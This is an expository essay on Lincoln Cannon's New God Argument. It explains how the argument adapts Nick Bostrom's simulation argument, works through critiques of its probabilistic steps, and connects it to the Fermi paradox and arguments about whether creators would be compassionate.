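# Lincoln Cannon's New God Argument and Nick Bostrom's Simulation Argument

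## Bostrom's simulation argument and what Cannon took from it

Lincoln Cannon formulated the New God Argument with Joseph West as a case for faith in God based on a belief about humanity's future. They argue that anyone who trusts that humanity will become a superhuman civilization, a technologically mature successor to our own, should also trust that such a civilization created our world and that such civilizations are more compassionate than we are. Cannon does not offer the argument as proof that God exists.

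Cannon is an American technologist and philosopher. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Lincoln Cannon, MBA*, he studied philosophy and then business at Brigham Young University and runs a company that sells products for human enhancement. In 2006 he co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, and he was its president until 2016. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use science and technology to extend their abilities far beyond present limits. The association combines that aim with the Mormon teaching that human beings are children of God who can grow into gods themselves. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as an independent nonprofit that does not speak for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, though most members come from a Mormon background. Cannon's *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* (2017) lists 29 members for 2006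 and 631 for 2016.

Cannon and West, another founding member, formulated the argument in 2008 and presented it with Chris Bradford at the Sunstone symposium in Salt Lake City on 9 August of that year. Their audience was largely Mormon, but they had written the argument for secular atheists. *The New God Argument Begins* (2008), the transcript Cannon published, explains that they aimed to show atheists that assumptions many of them already share lead to trust in beings that may qualify as gods. The presenters therefore kept religious words almost entirely out of the premises and used them only as titles for the parts.

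Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, gives a later date, saying the argument first appeared on Cannon's website in 2010. But Claremont Graduate University (2009) lists a March 2009 talk by West and Cannon on the argument's theological implications, and Prisco (2010), in *MTA*, calls the March 2010 text a revised version.

The part of the New God Argument about the origin of our world adapts a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In a 2007 blog post, *Are you living in worlds without end?*, Cannon paraphrased the paper's three alternatives. He concluded that if we ever run many simulated worlds like our own, we are very unlikely to be the first or only civilization to do so, and he later built on this conclusion.

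### How the simulation argument works

*Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that conscious experience depends on the right kind of computation, which things other than carbon-based nerve cells can also carry out. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this view, in which a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). He takes this as given and admits that it is not entirely uncontroversial. The argument fails for a reader who rejects it, because we have experiences and so could not be simulated people who lack them.

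Bostrom then estimates the computation needed for an ancestor simulation, his term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He multiplies this by the number of people who have ever lived and the length of their lives, and gets roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only designs already known in 2003, could perform about 10^42 operations per second. Even at the high end of the estimate, one ancestor simulation would take about a millionth of that computer's capacity for one second.

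These figures cover only the brains, not the world around them. Bostrom thinks simulating the surroundings would add little, because the simulation only has to be good enough that the people inside notice nothing odd. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If someone noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and run it again.

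The core of the argument is a piece of counting. Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilization before it becomes "posthuman", Bostrom's word for technologically mature. If a fraction f_p of civilizations reach that stage, and each of those runs N ancestor simulations on average, then for every H unsimulated people there are f_p·N·H simulated ones. The simulated share of everyone is f_p·N·H / (f_p·N·H + H), and H cancels out. Since some posthuman civilizations may have no interest in simulations, Bostrom also splits N into two factors, f_I and N_I. The result is:

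f_sim = f_p·f_I·N_I / (f_p·f_I·N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_p is the fraction of human-level technological civilizations that survive to a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals with both the interest and the resources.
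- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that those interested civilizations run.

If one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_p = 0.01), one in a hundred of those wants to run ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each of these runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000), the product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Nearly everyone would then live in a simulation, even though only one civilization in ten thousand runs any. A million is a low value for N_I by Bostrom's estimates, since a single planet-sized computer could run that many in about a second. With N_I at a million, simulated people would drop to half of the total only if the share of civilizations running simulations fell to one in a million.

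So f_sim is close to 1 unless f_p or f_I is close to zero, and at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The first alternative could be true even if we don't die out soon. Humanity might stay near its present level for a very long time, or technological civilization might collapse and leave small primitive societies behind. Bostrom points out that a widespread moral objection to simulating people who suffer would not be enough to make the second alternative true unless nearly every advanced civilization could also enforce a ban on individuals who disagreed. A newer argument for the second alternative is that civilizations would avoid running simulations out of self-interest,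 because doing so may give their own simulators, if they have any, a reason to shut them down. Bostrom replies on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that a tiny fraction of exceptions could still leave most people like us simulated. In the worked example, one civilization in ten thousand was more than enough.

There is one more step, because the third alternative describes a population and says nothing yet about any particular person in it. Bostrom bridges the gap with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose a person knows that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and has no information about which group he or she belongs to. That person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in being simulated should then equal x:

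Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it, someone who has never taken a DNA test should be 30% confident of carrying it, however much people differ in other ways. He also argues that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) applies the same reasoning to the suspicion that we live before anyone has built the simulations. He says this is possible, but if everyone in a mostly simulated population guessed it, nearly all of them would be wrong.

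The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts the argument up to this step but rejects the step itself. He considered four readings of the indifference principle and argued that none justifies the step. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misread the principle. The exchange matters because someone who sides with Weatherson can believe that most people like us are simulated without concluding anything about their own case.

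### A repair and a challenge

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) describe a mistake in the 2003 formula. It uses one average population, H, for all civilizations, so it can fail if those that never run simulations have vastly more people than those that do. Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest repairing it either by assuming that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, or by counting only people at a point in history like ours, such as the period around the first one-megahertz computer chip. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, reports errors in both repairs and proves corrected versions, but warns that these are much less impressive than the originals seemed.

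The astrophysicist Franco Vazza also disputes the estimate of the computing power required. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he calculated that even a low-resolution simulation of the Earth alone would need an impossible amount of computing power in any universe with physics like ours. Bostrom replies that such critiques "miss the point", because simulators need to produce only what the people inside the simulation would observe.

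Bostrom's reply is strong against Vazza's first two cases, which simulate the whole universe and the whole Earth in the finest possible detail. It is weaker against the low-resolution case. Vazza set its level of detail by the high-energy neutrinos that cross the planet and reach our detectors, and he argues that a world shared by many experimenters soon requires a detailed model of the Earth. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay accompanying a published response to Vazza, objects that he asserts this without showing it. The objection seems right, since simulators could perhaps feed the detectors suitable readings without simulating the neutrinos. However, neither Vazza nor Bostrom estimates the resources needed to keep such readings consistent across every laboratory on Earth.

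Cannon has also answered Vazza, in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025). He accepts the physics and mathematics but says Vazza overestimates what convincing experience would require and underestimates what a superintelligent civilization could do to obtain energy. As he notes, small changes in such assumptions can vastly change the result, which is a fair reason to doubt the word "impossible". His further claim that our own world is a "proof of concept" is weaker, because the existence of our world shows that such a world is possible, but not that a computer inside a similar world could produce one.

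### From three alternatives to a conclusion

Bostrom does not say which of the three alternatives holds. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among them. In the 2025 FAQ he gives each alternative some non-negligible probability. He assigns a "substantial probability" to the simulation hypothesis (the claim that we live in a simulation) but usually declines to give a number. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 text by Bostrom for a figure on the order of 20%. Many people tell Bostrom that they accept the argument and find it obvious which alternative is true, but they name different ones, and he considers many if not all of them overconfident.

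If the argument works, it establishes a link between beliefs about our future and beliefs about our origin. Evidence against the first two alternatives is evidence for the third. Bostrom writes that if humanity went on to run ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we live in one.

Cannon adopted this link and added premises, absent from Bostrom's argument, that rule out the first two alternatives. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, published in July 2026, he presents these premises as matters of trust rather than discoveries about the future, saying that we may have practical and moral reasons to trust that humanity will survive and go on to create many worlds. Anyone who shares that trust can move from Bostrom's three alternatives to the third, but a reader who follows Bostrom's 2003 advice cannot, because giving each alternative about a third of one's credence leaves the claim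 that someone made our world well short of probable. Cannon also widened Bostrom's claim to cover any method of making worlds, including computer simulation.

Version 4.0 has four parts. The second and third use Bostrom's three-way form, but only one premise in the whole argument, shown in bold, takes its content from him.

| Part | What Cannon assumes | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Courage Assumption | Our civilization probably will not become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman civilization. | (The next two parts both rely on this assumption.) |
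| Compassion Argument | Alignment Argument: either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are. Decentralization Assumption: we probably will decentralize power. | Superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are. |
| Creation Argument | **Generalized simulation argument (from Bostrom): either we probably will become extinct first, or as a superhuman civilization we probably will not create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.** Fecundity Assumption: we probably will create many such worlds. | A superhuman civilization probably created our world. |
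| God Conclusion | Nothing further. | Both of the conclusions above are true. |

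## From simulated worlds to created worlds: the Creation Argument

In *Generalized Simulation Argument*, written a few months before the Sunstone presentation, Cannon (2008) reduced Bostrom's three alternatives to two: either we almost certainly live in an ancestor simulation, or we will almost certainly never create many of them. He then replaced simulation with other technologies, including terraforming (making a planet habitable) and "cosmoforming" (making a universe). In the terraforming version, either we almost certainly live on a planet that someone terraformed and seeded with life, or we will almost certainly never do this to many planets like our own. The cosmoforming version makes the same claim about universes. Finally, he replaced the specific technologies with the word "create".

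Widening the argument from simulated to created worlds has some advantages. Bostrom's argument fails if computers cannot have experiences, but people on a terraformed planet would have ordinary brains. Bostrom referred Cannon to Dainton's *Innocence Lost* (2002), which had already partly widened the argument to include living brains that receive their experiences from a computer. The wider version also removes a problem that the philosopher David Chalmers raises in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Advanced civilizations might fill terraformed planets with biological people who have experiences like ours, and these people could outnumber the simulated ones. That would make it less likely that we are simulated, but Cannon counts these people as created too, so they support his conclusion.

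Cannon asked Bostrom whether the argument could be generalized, and Bostrom added an answer to his FAQ (question 16 at the time, question 19 in version 2.0). Bostrom agrees that the form carries over, but says that each case must be checked to see whether the empirical premises hold and whether the result is interesting. For terraforming, he lists several "potentially problematic" assumptions. Civilizations must be unable to detect directly that someone terraformed their planet. Those that terraform must do it to large numbers of planets, and creatures like us must evolve there. The time available is also limited, because people on a terraformed planet can work out the age of the universe. Whoever seeded the Earth would have had to reach maturity within the universe's first ten billion years or so.

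Bostrom finds cosmoforming easier to fit into the argument but less informative. Learning that no civilization can make a universe would not be very surprising, and learning that someone made ours would perhaps be less shocking than learning that we live in a computer. Cannon accepts the need for evidence, at least in principle. He says we should discard any version that contradicts what we observe, and that the argument gives no support to people who reject evolution.

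### How many worlds?

The result depends heavily on how many worlds each civilization makes. The earlier example, with f_p·f_I at 0.0001 and a million simulations for each civilization that runs any, gave a simulated share of about 99%. If each of these civilizations terraformed 100 planets instead, the product would be 0.01 and the created share would be 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. The argument has the same form, but with these numbers we would almost certainly live in a world that nobody made.

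The result changes again if creators are common. The last column below shows the case where 60% of civilizations survive and 60% of the survivors create worlds, so f_p·f_I is 0.36.

| Worlds made by each creating civilization | Created share if f_p·f_I = 0.0001 | Created share if f_p·f_I = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 99.9997% |

So an optimist about civilizations can reach Cannon's conclusion with terraforming alone, provided that each of the 100 planets produces about as many people like us as an original planet does. A pessimist needs an enormous number of created worlds, which only computing seems likely to supply. If civilizations make a million simulations and 100 terraformed planets each, then nearly all created worlds are simulations, and "someone created our world" means almost the same as "we live in a simulation". The generalization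 matters most if simulating people turns out to be impossible, because the other methods would then have to supply all the created worlds.

Moving away from ancestor simulations creates another problem. Jonathan Cannon, a Mormon chemistry teacher, doubts in Rational Faiths' *Simulation Argument* that advanced civilizations will run many detailed simulations of their ancestors. He expects them to care more about new futures and new children than about replaying the past, and so prefers creation to simulation. But the more a created world differs from its creators' past, the harder it is to argue that we should treat ourselves as a random pick from everyone in such worlds. Bostrom says he focused on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether a principle of indifference applies to observers who differ greatly from one another. Version 4.0 avoids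 this problem by requiring worlds that "emulate our evolutionary history", which excludes much of what Jonathan Cannon hopes for.

### From "one of three" to a conclusion

Cannon names the three alternatives in version 4.0 the Extinction, Abstinence and Creation Hypotheses. Abstinence means that we, as a superhuman civilization, will not create many worlds like our past. With these names the deduction is short:

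1. Probably extinction, or probably abstinence, or probably creation (generalized simulation argument).
2. Probably not extinction (Courage Assumption).
3. Probably not abstinence (Fecundity Assumption).
4. So, probably creation.

Bostrom's argument stops at line 1. Lines 2 and 3 each remove an alternative, and only creation remains.

In 2008, Cannon supported the third line by pointing out that we already run ever more detailed simulations, work on settling space, and study how the universe formed. With so many possible methods, he found it hard to imagine that an advanced civilization would be incapable of all of them, and harder still that all such civilizations would choose not to use any. This is reasonable up to a point. Having many possible methods makes it more likely that at least one works, but it doesn't make it more likely that one works a million times. Wójtowicz is harsher and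 calls Cannon's reasons tentative futuristic visions.

In a 2016 critique, Killian objected that Bostrom's argument does not allow choosing one of its alternatives, so Cannon cannot use it to arrive at the third. Cannon replied that one may choose between them for reasons outside the argument. Cannon is right about the logic, and Bostrom says much the same. If we discovered that nearly every civilization meets some unavoidable hazard, extinction would become more probable and simulation less so. The opposite would happen if we came close to technological maturity with no danger in sight.

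But Cannon's outside reasons are largely practical, unlike Bostrom's examples, which are all evidence. Cannon (2025) writes in *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* that active trust in survival and creation makes them more probable, because we work to bring them about. That may be true of our own future, but our work cannot change whether an earlier civilization survived and made us.

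Wójtowicz also sees a contradiction in saying that superhumanity comes from humanity and humanity from superhumanity. This objection fails because, as Cannon (2025) answers in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, superhuman civilizations can exist both before and after us, just as a person can be both a descendant and an ancestor. The version Wójtowicz examined made this confusion easy by using "superhumanity" for both the earlier and the later civilizations, whereas version 4.0 calls the creator "a superhuman civilization".

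### Why there must have been earlier civilizations

A more serious problem comes from the word "we". In 2008 the second alternative was about what "any advanced civilization" does, but in version 4.0 it is about what we will do. Brian Eggleston, in a review of Bostrom's paper on a Stanford course website, points out that if we do create a million worlds, we know we are not in any of them, because we made them. Our world could therefore be a created one only if somebody else made it.

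Eggleston expresses this as a missing factor in Bostrom's count. Bostrom could take it for granted that at least one civilization with the potential to run simulations exists, since ours does. Once we exclude our own simulations, we need the probability that some other such civilization exists, which Eggleston writes as P(W). The expected number of simulated people who could be us is then

P(W) · [1 − P(DOOM | W)] · N · H

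where P(DOOM | W) is the probability that such a civilization fails before it can run simulations, N is the number of simulations, and H is the number of people in each. If P(W) is very small, we can expect to survive and run any number of simulations without concluding that we are simulated.

A defender of Bostrom could reply by supposing that an original humanity runs a million perfect copies of its own history, including the moment when it starts the simulations. Everyone in the copies also remembers making a million worlds and thinks "we cannot be in the worlds we made". Nearly all of those who then conclude that nobody simulated them are wrong. Chalmers reports that Bostrom reasons this way, but calls the reasoning highly controversial and notes that it does not obviously apply when the created people have different experiences from their creators. Terraformed planets would hardly ever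 repeat their makers' history in such detail, so Cannon needs another answer for them.

Cannon's answer is a principle of technological uniformity, which he proposed in *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation* in May 2025. According to this principle, if one civilization achieves a feasible and beneficial technology, other civilizations in similar conditions probably have achieved it or will, unless their physics or values are radically different. He argues that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence that we are special. He gives many examples of independent invention. Camera-like eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and in the ancestors of the octopus, flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, and people began farming and writing in several places with little or no contact.

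The principle makes it more plausible that another civilization, if there is one, would also learn to create worlds, but it is much weaker evidence that there is one. Its wording presupposes "other civilizations", whose existence Eggleston questions. It also covers civilizations that have achieved the technology *or will*, and those that haven't yet achieved it cannot have made us. The examples all come from one planet on which life already existed, so they aren't evidence of how often life or intelligence starts. Our failure to detect other civilizations is some evidence on that. Cannon concedes that if we were the only civilization ever to run simulations, the three-way argument would collapse.

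In December 2025 Cannon put Eggleston's factor into the formula, under the name P(OTHERS). In Bostrom's notation, with N now counting worlds created by any method, the share of people who live in created worlds is

P(OTHERS)·f_p·f_I·N / (P(OTHERS)·f_p·f_I·N + 1)

He defines P(OTHERS) as the fraction of all worlds that produce human-like civilizations before ours. When it is 1, the created share in the example with a million worlds is still 99%. When it is 0.001, the product drops from 100 to 0.1, and the created share falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

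Even 9% may be too high. The online calculator that accompanies the formula describes P(OTHERS) as the odds that other human-like civilizations existed before us, which is closer to what Eggleston meant. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that any did should be 99% confident of being created if they did and close to 0% confident if they did not, for a weighted average of about 0.1%. Getting 9% also requires assuming that a hypothesis is more credible the more people would exist if it were true, which philosophers dispute.

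Cannon's final formula avoids all these low numbers by taking P(OTHERS) ≈ 1 as a condition, and the calculator fixes the value at 1 for both of his own models on the grounds of technological uniformity. So the Bayesian version works out what follows if human-like civilizations were common before ours, without establishing that they were.

### What "probably" has to mean

Every line of the deduction contains the word "probably". Wójtowicz shows that the deduction is valid only if the word means a chance of more than 50%. He cites a survey in which most people put it at 75% to 80%, but answers ranged from 45% to 85%. If 45% is enough, something with a 55% chance probably will happen and also probably will not, and the Fecundity Assumption no longer excludes abstinence. Cannon calls this point "true, important, but not problematic", and says the argument is as strong as its assumptions are probable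 to the person judging it.

A threshold of 50% repairs the deduction but makes the first premise doubtful. Suppose someone is 60% confident that civilizations like ours generally survive, and 60% confident that, if they do, they generally create many worlds. This person accepts both of Cannon's assumptions. Suppose also that there were plenty of earlier civilizations, so Eggleston's objection does not arise. The person's credence that civilizations both survive and create many worlds is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Only in that case did someone almost certainly create our world, so the person's credence in a created world is also about 0.36. The person's credence in extinction is 0.4, as is their credence in abstinence given survival. None of the three alternatives is probable, so line 1 of the deduction is false for this person.

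The result is very different if the two 0.6s are frequencies, so that 60% of civilizations survive and 60% of the survivors create worlds. Then the last column of the table applies. Creators definitely exist, and at 36% of civilizations there are more than enough of them to push the created share above 99.99% if each creates a million worlds. If the 0.6s are credences, we don't know whether our universe has many creators or hardly any, and adding more worlds to the first kind of universe does not make the second kind less likely.

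Bostrom has used both readings. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, the first alternative is that the human species is "very likely" to go extinct, which is a claim about our chances. In 2009 he restated it as a claim about almost all civilizations at our level. Chalmers points out that "A or B" and "C is probable if B is true" together imply only that "A or C" is probable, not that either A is true or C is probable.

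Cannon's Bayesian version has a related slip. He concludes that at least one of our credences in extinction, abstinence and creation must be close to 1. But he defines abstinence there as surviving and then not creating worlds. If half of all civilizations survive and none of the survivors create worlds, the credences are 0.5 for extinction, 0.5 for abstinence and 0 for creation. He could fix this by making the credence in abstinence conditional on survival.

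The argument still works for a reader who is confident enough in both assumptions. Two credences of 0.9 give a credence of 0.81 in a created world, and two equal credences give more than 0.5 if each is above about 0.71. The version that Wójtowicz examined had no "probably" in its survival assumption, and with survival certain, a credence of 0.6 in creation would have been enough. But in version 4.0, "probably", in the sense of more than 50%, is too weak to support the conclusion.

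The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, reaches a similar result for simulations. He merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations, and gives it even odds against the hypothesis that somebody does. If N_sim is the total number of simulated worlds under the second hypothesis, the probability that we are *not* simulated is

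1/2 + 1/(2(N_sim + 1))

With a million simulations, the probability that we are simulated is 0.4999995, and it stays below one half however many simulations there are. Kipping calls one half the most generous figure possible, but this depends on his even starting odds. Someone who initially gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.36 or 0.81 ends just below that figure. Whatever the starting odds, our credence in being simulated cannot exceed our credence that anyone runs simulations.

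Kipping also calculates that if we began running such simulations ourselves, it would become very probable that we are simulated. This seems to support Cannon, who trusts that we will create many worlds, but the result depends on simulated civilizations running simulations of their own. In Kipping's formula, the probability that we would be the original civilization is λ/N_sim, where λ is the number of simulations that each simulating civilization runs. If no simulated civilization runs any, λ equals N_sim and the probability is 1, so starting to run simulations would prove that we are not simulated.

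This case is plausible. Bostrom expects that, unless the original universe allows infinite computation, most civilizations may be simulated ones that never run simulations themselves, because their simulators can stop them before they use too much computing power. Harris likewise argues that successfully running a simulation would be evidence against living in one with such limits.

The move from "simulate" to "create" could help Cannon here, because some kinds of created worlds don't have to share their creators' resources. Jonathan Cannon describes universes that begin inside black holes, an idea from the physicist Lee Smolin. If a universe can have zero total energy, as some physicists suggest, its inhabitants could make more universes without running out of anything. If the people in each universe made ten billion more that also produced people, created universes would soon vastly outnumber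 the rest, and nearly all civilizations that make universes would live in a created one. But nobody knows whether black holes contain new universes, or whether anyone could produce one that leads to people like us.

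## The Fermi paradox and the case for benevolent creators

The Creation Argument requires civilizations older than ours, but nobody has ever observed one. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this problem in 1950, when he asked colleagues over lunch where everybody was. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, the observable universe has about as many galaxies, and many planetary systems are much older than our own. If even a tiny share of them produced technological civilizations, some should have had time to reach us or become visible. The conflict between this expectation and the lack of observations is known as the Fermi paradox.

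In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treated the paradox as a warning. He listed the steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across the universe: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and finally an explosion of colonization. Nothing we can see has completed the last step, so at least one of the steps must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter. We may have already passed it by luck, but if it lies ahead, almost every civilization at our stage fails to expand, and we probably will too.

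This is why Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. Bostrom (2008) reasoned in *Where Are They?* that if life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life then could not be the filter, so the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more early steps as the filter.

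Bostrom also considered whether many other civilizations might exist but stay hidden. He thought this unlikely, because a single expansionist civilization could fill the galaxy. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach all the galaxy's planets within a couple of million years, and even at a hundredth of the speed of light they would need only about twenty million. He could not rule out that every civilization is hiding, but he set the possibility aside.

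### The Angel Argument

Cannon took up this possibility at Sunstone in August 2008, a few months after Bostrom's essay appeared. He called his reasoning the Angel Argument:

1. Either simple life is rare, or our civilization will probably die out before it becomes advanced, or advanced civilizations are probably common.
2. Simple life is common.
3. We probably will not go extinct first (the Courage Assumption, then called the Faith Position).
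4. So advanced civilizations are probably common.

If a probe found life on Mars, Bostrom would expect humanity to fail. Cannon said we would instead have a moral responsibility to keep trusting in our survival, and so to conclude that advanced civilizations exist but we have failed to recognize them. Their actions might look like magic to us and might even help cause some religious experiences.

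The first line has a gap because the filter could lie between simple life and us. In that case, simple life would be common and we could survive, but advanced civilizations would still be extremely rare. Bostrom names a good candidate, the step from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as we know, happened only once. In *Trust in Posthumanity and the New God Argument*, Cannon (2010) tried to close the gap by pointing out that our ancestors became complex at an accelerating rate, which suggests that the later steps were easier than the first.

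Hanson had already given a reason to distrust this inference. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the two hardest would normally take 10 hours and 100 hours. They will almost always fail. But in the rare cases where they open all five, those two locks take about 14 minutes each on average, even though one is ten times harder. Anyone who can look back on a history of evolution is like someone who opened all the locks, so the time a step took is little evidence of how improbable it was.

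Cannon also said that a lack of evidence for advanced civilizations is not evidence against them. That is true only if we would not expect to notice them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such civilizations exist nearby, and a 90% chance that we would see some sign of them if they did. After we find no sign, that person should lower the 50% to about 9%. Cannon needs to show that advanced civilizations would usually be invisible to us, not just that they might be.

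The Angel Argument was a separate part of the New God Argument and never a premise of the Creation Argument. Cannon (2014), in *New God Argument Version 3.0*, dropped it as redundant, since anyone who concludes that a superhuman civilization created our world has also concluded that one has existed. Although its conclusion was redundant, its reasoning was meant to show that other civilizations exist without first assuming anything about creation. Such support could have helped defend the Creation Argument against Eggleston's objection.

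### Does the silence count against creators?

The lack of visible alien civilizations counts most heavily against the terraforming version of the Creation Argument. Whoever seeded the Earth would have lived in our universe, come here billions of years ago, and then left no visible mark on the planets and stars around us. Hanson finds it plausible that a civilization would keep a few nature preserves, but not that it would leave most places untouched, since rivals who used the resources would have an advantage. Our galaxy looks much like its neighbors, so a preserve that explained what we see would have to include them too.

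We would not see creators in our sky if they simulated our world or made our universe from outside, but the silence is still indirect evidence about them. Cannon's argument concerns created worlds that emulate their creators' past, so the creators presumably began in a universe much like ours, with a similar filter. If that filter comes before our stage, civilizations like ours are very rare but may usually survive. Bostrom's f_p counts only civilizations that have reached our level, so it could still be high, and simulated people could still outnumber everyone else. If the filter comes after our stage, f_p is close to zero and the Courage Assumption is probably false.

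So Cannon should share Bostrom's hope that Mars is lifeless. The Angel Argument started from the premise that simple life is common, but discovering that it is would make our survival look less likely. A filter behind us, however, would make it less likely that anyone came before us. Bostrom notes that even then, if the universe is infinite, other civilizations almost certainly exist somewhere. They could never reach or contact us, though, so they could be our creators only if they made our world, for example as a simulation.

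### Three reasons to expect benevolence

Even if someone created our world, the creators might be cruel or indifferent. In 2008 the presenters offered three "Charity Arguments" against this.

The first argument, from angels, relies on the conclusion of the Angel Argument. Any advanced civilization within reach could probably have stopped our progress, as a person could destroy an anthill. Since none has, any such civilization must be at least benevolent enough to let us get this far. The presenters called this the weakest of the three arguments, and their own example shows why, since most people who leave an anthill alone have not noticed it or do not care about it.

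The second argument, from faith, is about survival. Weapons improve faster than defenses. By the presenters' chronology, millions of years passed between the first spears and spears with fire-hardened points, but less than a thousand between the first confirmed use of gunpowder and the atomic bomb. Body armor still protects only parts of the body, and nothing protects a city from a nuclear explosion. The presenters asked the audience to imagine a weapon that could destroy the planet and cost only a few dollars. With people as they are now, such a weapon would almost certainly doom us, so any civilization that survives to become advanced has probably become more benevolent.

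The third argument, from creation, adapts a passage in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, where Bostrom points out that simulators may themselves be simulated. They cannot rule out that someone is watching them and will reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards. Even the people at the bottom level, whom nobody simulated, cannot be sure of this, so they too may have a reason to behave ethically. Everyone else then has more reason to do so, in what Bostrom calls "a truly virtuous circle". The presenters concluded that our creators probably treat us as they hope their own creators treat them. They found the fear of punishment less persuasive than a comparison with parents, who are usually kind to their children because they love them.

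Bostrom offered this as speculation, and it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from it. Our creators would have to believe that their own creators are watching, care about morality, and consider kindness to simulated people part of it. If those higher creators care instead about courage or interesting art, the same incentive would make our creators brave or artistic. The comparison with parents is also inconclusive. Evolution gave human parents strong feelings for their children, but people have no such feelings for the characters in their video games, and nobody knows whether our creators would regard us more like children or more like those characters.

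### How the argument came to be about power

In *New God Argument Version 2.0*, Cannon (2010) kept only the second Charity Argument, because it was best suited to formal statement, and renamed it the Benevolence Argument. Its premise then changed several times. Each version below also assumes that humanity survives, and version 3.0 relies on the Creation Argument as well.

| Version | What Cannon assumes | What he concludes |
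|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (2010) | Posthumans probably have increased faster in destructive than in defensive capacity. | They probably are more benevolent than us. |
| 3.0 (2014) | Posthumanity will cultivate compassion by connecting experientially with its creations. | It probably is more compassionate *toward us* than we can imagine. |
| 3.1 (2015) | Posthumanity probably would have more destructive capacity than humanity. | It probably would be more compassionate than us. |
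| 3.2 (2015) | The same, but the destructive capacity is decentralized. | The same. |
| 3.4 (2019) | Superhumanity probably would have more decentralized power of any kind. | The same. |
| 4.0 (2026) | We, as a superhuman civilization, probably will decentralize power. | Superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are. |

Version 3.0 was an experiment, and in *New God Argument Version 3.1*, Cannon (2015) went back to destructive capacity. Later that year he added the word "decentralized". In version 3.2, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he explained that highly centralized destructive capacity might not require more cooperation or compassion, though he thought this unlikely. The change was important because a civilization can survive without anyone becoming kinder if one ruler controls all the weapons.

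In version 4.0, Cannon names this exception the Singleton Hypothesis and makes it the second alternative of the Alignment Argument, after extinction and before greater compassion. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Cannon uses the Decentralization Assumption to rule it out.

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In *New God Argument Version 3.4*, Cannon (2019) applies the idea to intelligent beings of any kind, starting from two ideas developed by AI researchers. The first is that we can infer little about a being's final goals from its level of intelligence, so we should not assume that a superintelligence will care about human welfare. The second is that beings with very different final goals will still seek many of the same resources, so they will meet and must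 choose between conquest and cooperation. He adds from game theory that beings of roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate. On this view, a balance of power makes powerful beings safe for one another, whatever their final goals.

Machine intelligence plays only a small part in the argument. Wójtowicz quotes Cannon's remark that some technologists think machines may destroy us unless we ensure their friendliness, "at least as instrumental cooperation if not as internalized compassion".

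### Does survival require compassion?

Wójtowicz accepts that our destructive power will probably grow, but he finds Cannon's step from there to compassion "hardly convincing" and says Cannon offers little to justify it. In his reply, Cannon agreed that the transitions in the argument and the word "compassion" needed more explanation.

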